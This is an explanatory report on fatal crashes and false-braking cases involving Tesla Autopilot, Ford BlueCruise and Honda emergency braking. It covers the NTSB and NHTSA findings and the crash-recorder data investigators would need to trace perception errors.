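On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a semitrailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. Tesla's first public explanation was that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. In its 2017 report, the NTSB instead found that Tesla had not designed the car's systems to identify a truck crossing the car's path, because AEB at that time was meant mainly for vehicles ahead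 in the same lane.

These explanations call for different remedies. A camera with a wider brightness range might distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, but it would not help if the software had no response to crossing traffic. An investigator could test for this by driving a car with the same software version towards a dark trailer target under an overcast sky. If the car still failed to brake, the bright sky could not be the whole explanation.

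Autopilot used the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel as a sign of his attention. It detected that force for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). This is weak evidence of inattention, since a driver can watch the road without holding the wheel. His failure to react to a large, obvious hazard is stronger evidence, because an attentive driver would have had enough time to respond.

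### Wrong steering in Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and into the gore, the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit ramp. It accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph in the last three seconds before it hit the damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died.

Each function failed for a different reason. The NTSB's 2020 report attributes the steering error to limitations in the software that processed the camera's images, so this was a perception failure. Worn lane markings may have contributed. AEB's failure to respond was a design limit, because Tesla had not designed it to detect a crash cushion. With no vehicle ahead, cruise control was simply returning to the speed the driver had set.

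The driver was playing a game on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. Investigators could therefore rule out that he had steered into the gore himself.

He had earlier told his family that the car steered towards the same spot. A complaint like this helps locate the cause. Dirt on the camera or a misaligned mount would cause errors on other roads too, so an error that recurs only in one place probably comes from the road's appearance there. Investigators can check by driving another car with the same software past the spot.

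### How the Ford BlueCruise cars treated stationary vehicles

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera monitors their eyes. In early 2024, two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Both cars had a forward camera and five radars.

| Function | Response to something stationary ahead |
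|---|---|
| Cruise control | None above 65 mph, if the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving |
| AEB for vehicles | Brakes only if the combined camera and radar data reach the top confidence level, 5 on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| AEB for pedestrians | Operates only up to 50 mph |
| Forward collision warning | Has no set confidence level |

Ford told the NTSB that it had chosen the 65 mph rule to avoid false braking for signs, overpasses and bridge supports. Both cars were going faster than 70 mph, so cruise control would not have slowed for a stationary vehicle even with a perfect image. The owner's manual did not mention the rule.

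AEB is harder to classify. According to the manual, it could detect moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, though less well at night. After the crashes, Ford said it would not expect current AEB systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. The NTSB accepted that both crashes were probably beyond the system's capabilities. But the manual did not state this limit, so drivers could not allow for it. They could not learn of it from the car's good ratings either, because the tests with a stopped vehicle had only covered speeds up to 80 km/h (50 mph).

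The cars recorded separately whether the driver had switched AEB off and whether the software had requested braking. In both crashes, AEB was on but did not request braking. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, Volvo's AEB was off.

### San Antonio: no record of what the camera detected

On 24 February 2024, one of the Fords was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of a lit highway in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a stationary Honda CR-V. The weather was clear, and the Honda was in the line of sight for about 400 m, or 12 seconds. At least some of its rear lights were probably on. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for impairment.

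The Ford's main recording module saved nothing from the crash. There are no forward images and no data on whether either sensor detected the Honda. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. Without that data, an investigator cannot tell whether AEB missed the Honda or detected it with too little confidence to brake.

The driver's part is much clearer. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the central screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. He had been following directions to a charging station. The car had alerted him twice to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. But in the final five seconds the monitoring software rated him attentive, because a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds reset its timer.

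The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause and the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. It also estimated the effect of better AEB that could just avoid a stopped vehicle from 62 mph. Such a system must start braking at least 146 feet (45 m) away, and braking at that distance from 74 mph would have cut the impact speed to about 39 mph. In a study cited by the NTSB, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

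### Philadelphia: a visible car that the camera system did not treat as a threat

On 3 March 2024, the other Ford was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia when it hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra, which struck a Toyota Prius in front of it. The drivers of both stopped cars died. This time the module saved data from the last two seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, from combined camera and radar data |
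|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead |
| 0.2 to 0 | The same vehicle; the software requests a collision warning |

The confidence level stayed at 0 throughout. The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar, because the camera system never registered a threat. The camera's checks for blockage and environmental problems reported nothing unusual.

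Yet an image saved one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 m away, with what appears to be a person beside it. The camera was therefore not blinded, and the failure occurred somewhere between capturing the image and assessing the threat. The detector may have missed the Elantra, or the software may have detected it and judged it to be outside the car's path. The module recorded only the vehicle that the software considered directly ahead, so the software could have tracked the Elantra without the module saving the track.

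The strict confidence rule for AEB probably made no difference in the last moments before impact. With the half-second delay assumed in earlier sections, a car that started to respond 0.4 seconds before impact would have hit the Elantra before its brakes took hold. If the car had detected the Elantra two seconds before impact, about 64 m away, braking at 8 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 35 mph. At the work zone's 45 mph limit, a car needs only about 35 m to stop, so detection at 64 m would have prevented the crash. The driver's speed was also outside the range in which pedestrian AEB could respond to the person beside the Elantra.

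The monitoring software recorded that the driver was looking ahead for the last five seconds. A photograph from the driver-facing camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the software classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. The agency also estimated her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the state's standard. Because "driver attentive" in a crash record also comes from a camera and software, an investigator has to check it like any other output.

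Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads speed-limit signs, was almost certainly off. It allows at most 20 mph over the limit, so it would have held the car to 65 mph if it had read the work-zone signs. The NTSB had to infer this because the car does not record whether the function is on.

### Two inquiries into false braking

Investigators often have only drivers' descriptions of false braking, because most cases don't involve a crash that would trigger a recording. NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla and Honda both concern sudden braking with nothing in the way but involve different functions.

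The Tesla case, PE22002, covered cruise control, Autopilot and FSD in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case. The inquiry did not cover AEB, a separate function that stays active whether or not cruise control is on and gives visible and audible warnings when it brakes. An investigator with only a driver's account can therefore ask whether cruise control was on and whether a warning sounded.

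The Honda investigations concern AEB itself. The first began in February 2022 and became an engineering analysis, EA24002, in April 2024. It covers about 2.99 million 2017 to 2022 CR-Vs and 2018 to 2022 Accords, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. The second began in March 2024 and covered 250,712 Insights and Passports, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). NHTSA later upgraded it to EA25002 and added the 2023 Passport, according to the agency's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025).

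| | Tesla, PE22002 | Honda CR-V and Accord, EA24002 | Honda Insight and Passport, EA25002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Cruise control, Autopilot, FSD | AEB | AEB |
| Date of figures | June 2026 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
| Vehicles | 695,000 | 2.99 million | 295,125 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Complaints per 1,000 vehicles | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alleged crashes | None | 31 | 3 |

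In EA24002, 50 complaints also alleged an injury. According to NHTSA, adding the manufacturer's reports and removing duplicates raised the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. *Honda Preliminary Evaluation PE22003*, the closing text of the earlier case as copied on the website CarComplaints, gives 40 crashes and 84 injury incidents. Both texts describe the same upgrade, so these totals are approximate.

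### What the manufacturers say, and why the outcomes differ

Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood AEB and its limitations. Such misunderstanding may explain some complaints, such as when the car braked for a real vehicle that the driver considered harmless. It does not explain why the car would brake on an empty road. Many owners also said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Failure to reproduce the braking is weak evidence against a fault, because the fault may occur only at a particular bridge at a particular time of day.

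NHTSA asked Tesla for its assessment of the false braking, but the closing document does not include the company's explanation. It records that Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 aimed at unexpected slowing.

NHTSA closed the Tesla case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. It had identified no collisions, the cars had stayed in their lanes, and drivers had typically overridden the braking with the accelerator. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency judged the demonstrated hazard to be low but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

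The difference in alleged crashes is too large to dismiss as chance. If Tesla complaints had alleged crashes as often as those about the CR-V and Accord, there would have been about 28 alleged Tesla crashes. One plausible reason is that AEB is meant to brake harder than cruise control. Another may be that drivers using cruise control already expect the car to change speed by itself.

Such braking can still be dangerous despite the Tesla result. If a car loses 20 mph evenly over two seconds and the driver behind does not react in that time, the gap shrinks by 9 m. At 70 mph, a driver following half a second behind is only 16 m back. With the cars' speeds now differing by 20 mph, the remaining 7 m would close in less than a second.

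No recall or closing document for EA24002 or EA25002 had been found by late 2026, so both cases are probably still open and the crashes remain allegations.

### Whether shadows and the loss of radar caused the braking

Many Tesla complaints described sunny roads with shadows on them. That fits a camera error, because a shadow changes the image but gives no radar echo. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras only.

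The complaints don't prove that sunlight or the loss of radar caused the problem. If 60% of complaints mention sun, but 60% of miles driven on cruise control are also sunny, the figure is no evidence that sunlight matters. The loss of radar coincided with a new perception system, so the new software could have caused the problem on its own. A better test would compare complaints per mile on cruise control between cars with and without radar, in the same months and weather.

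Readers can at least check the drivers' accounts. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists the reference numbers of all 1,182 complaints.

The Honda systems used both cameras and radar. *Forward Collision Avoidance*, the CarComplaints entry for EA24002, lists the case under camera, radar and software. A false radar echo, a misread image or a poor rule for combining the two inputs could each cause the braking. The published documents do not identify which did, so the Honda figures cannot be used to count camera errors.

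### Why complaint counts rise and fall

The number of complaints depends on publicity as well as on the fault. NHTSA had 99 Tesla complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 when it opened the case in February 2022. Another 868, nearly three-quarters of the total, came later. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the case and media articles. The later decline could mean that the updates worked, but owners may also have lost interest or grown used to the braking.

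The first Honda case opened with 278 complaints, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Investigates 1.7 Million Hondas for Random Braking* (2022). The total of 1,294 two years later covers more model years, so the increase does not show that the braking became more frequent.

Many owners complain only to the manufacturer. Tesla had 25,731 reports, about 22 for each complaint to NHTSA. Honda knew of 1,991 reports for the CR-V and Accord, about 1.5 for each complaint to NHTSA. Companies collect and count reports differently, so these totals are not comparable.

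Most importantly, nobody outside the companies knows how many miles drivers have covered with the function on. A useful rate would divide the number of false brakings by those miles. Complaints per 1,000 vehicles don't account for how long the cars have been on the road or how often drivers use cruise control.

### Which crashes reach the regulator

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. They must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if it involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deploys or if a vehicle needs towing. Until June 2025, they had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes with vulnerable road users, and five days for the rest. The limit is now five days for all.

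This rule leaves out a large part of this report's subject, because manufacturers do not have to report a crash in which AEB misses a pedestrian or brakes falsely while a person is driving without partial automation.

Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Its cars did not transmit data on airbag deployment. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of all reports, while Ford had reported 35. The NTSB thinks crashes are probably underreported, because more than half of the 2023 vehicles from nine other large manufacturers, including Ford, had lane centring.

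Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars transmitted. Excluding those crashes leaves about 415, still far more than the 99 from the next manufacturer. Better detection therefore explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all. The rest could reflect more cars, more use or more crashes per mile, and the database has no mileage data to distinguish these.

Company statistics do not supply the missing information. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety figures.

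### The data that would identify a corrupted image

US rules on crash recorders do not require any data about partial automation. A December 2024 amendment lengthened the required recording before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds but did not add this data. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a planned proposal to require it. The EU requires recorders in all new cars to store the state of the car's safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

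The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require records of whether each system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. These would identify a disabled function and help explain the driver's response. They would not show whether glare, dirt or an altered sign had misled the software, which takes further data:

| Data | What an investigator could learn | What the Fords saved |
|---|---|---|
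| Full-resolution forward images | Whether the hazard was visible and the image was degraded or altered | One small image a second from two seconds before impact in Philadelphia; none in San Antonio |
| Every track, with class, confidence and sensor | Where the error arose | Only the vehicle directly ahead, for two seconds, in Philadelphia |
| Image-quality checks | Whether the software noticed a problem | Normal readings in Philadelphia |
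| Alerts requested and given | Whether the driver received a warning | For collision warnings, only the request, in Philadelphia |
| Software version, settings and camera calibration | How to repeat the calculation | Software version known; some settings not recorded |

The road images measured only 160 by 120 pixels. Reducing a 1,280 by 960 image from the camera in the earlier examples to that size merges every 64 pixels into one and leaves a car 30 m away about 7 pixels wide. An investigator might still recognise the car but could not detect a fine adversarial pattern or reproduce what the network received. The Ford in San Antonio, the same model, stored a picture of its driver at 1,280 by 963 pixels, so the hardware could save larger images.

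An investigator who has the full images and the right software version can run the images again to check that the error recurs, then change only the suspected cause, for example by replacing a patterned sign with a plain one. If the software then recognises the hazard, the pattern probably caused the error. For dirt or glare, the investigator has to film the scene again with a clean windscreen or in different light, because editing cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded.

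Investigators can use data from other cars to tell whether a problem lies in the road or in the car. If several cars make the same error at one place, investigators should examine the signs, paint and light there. If one car makes the error everywhere, they should examine its windscreen and camera. They should also photograph the scene quickly, before anyone removes a sticker or repaints a line.
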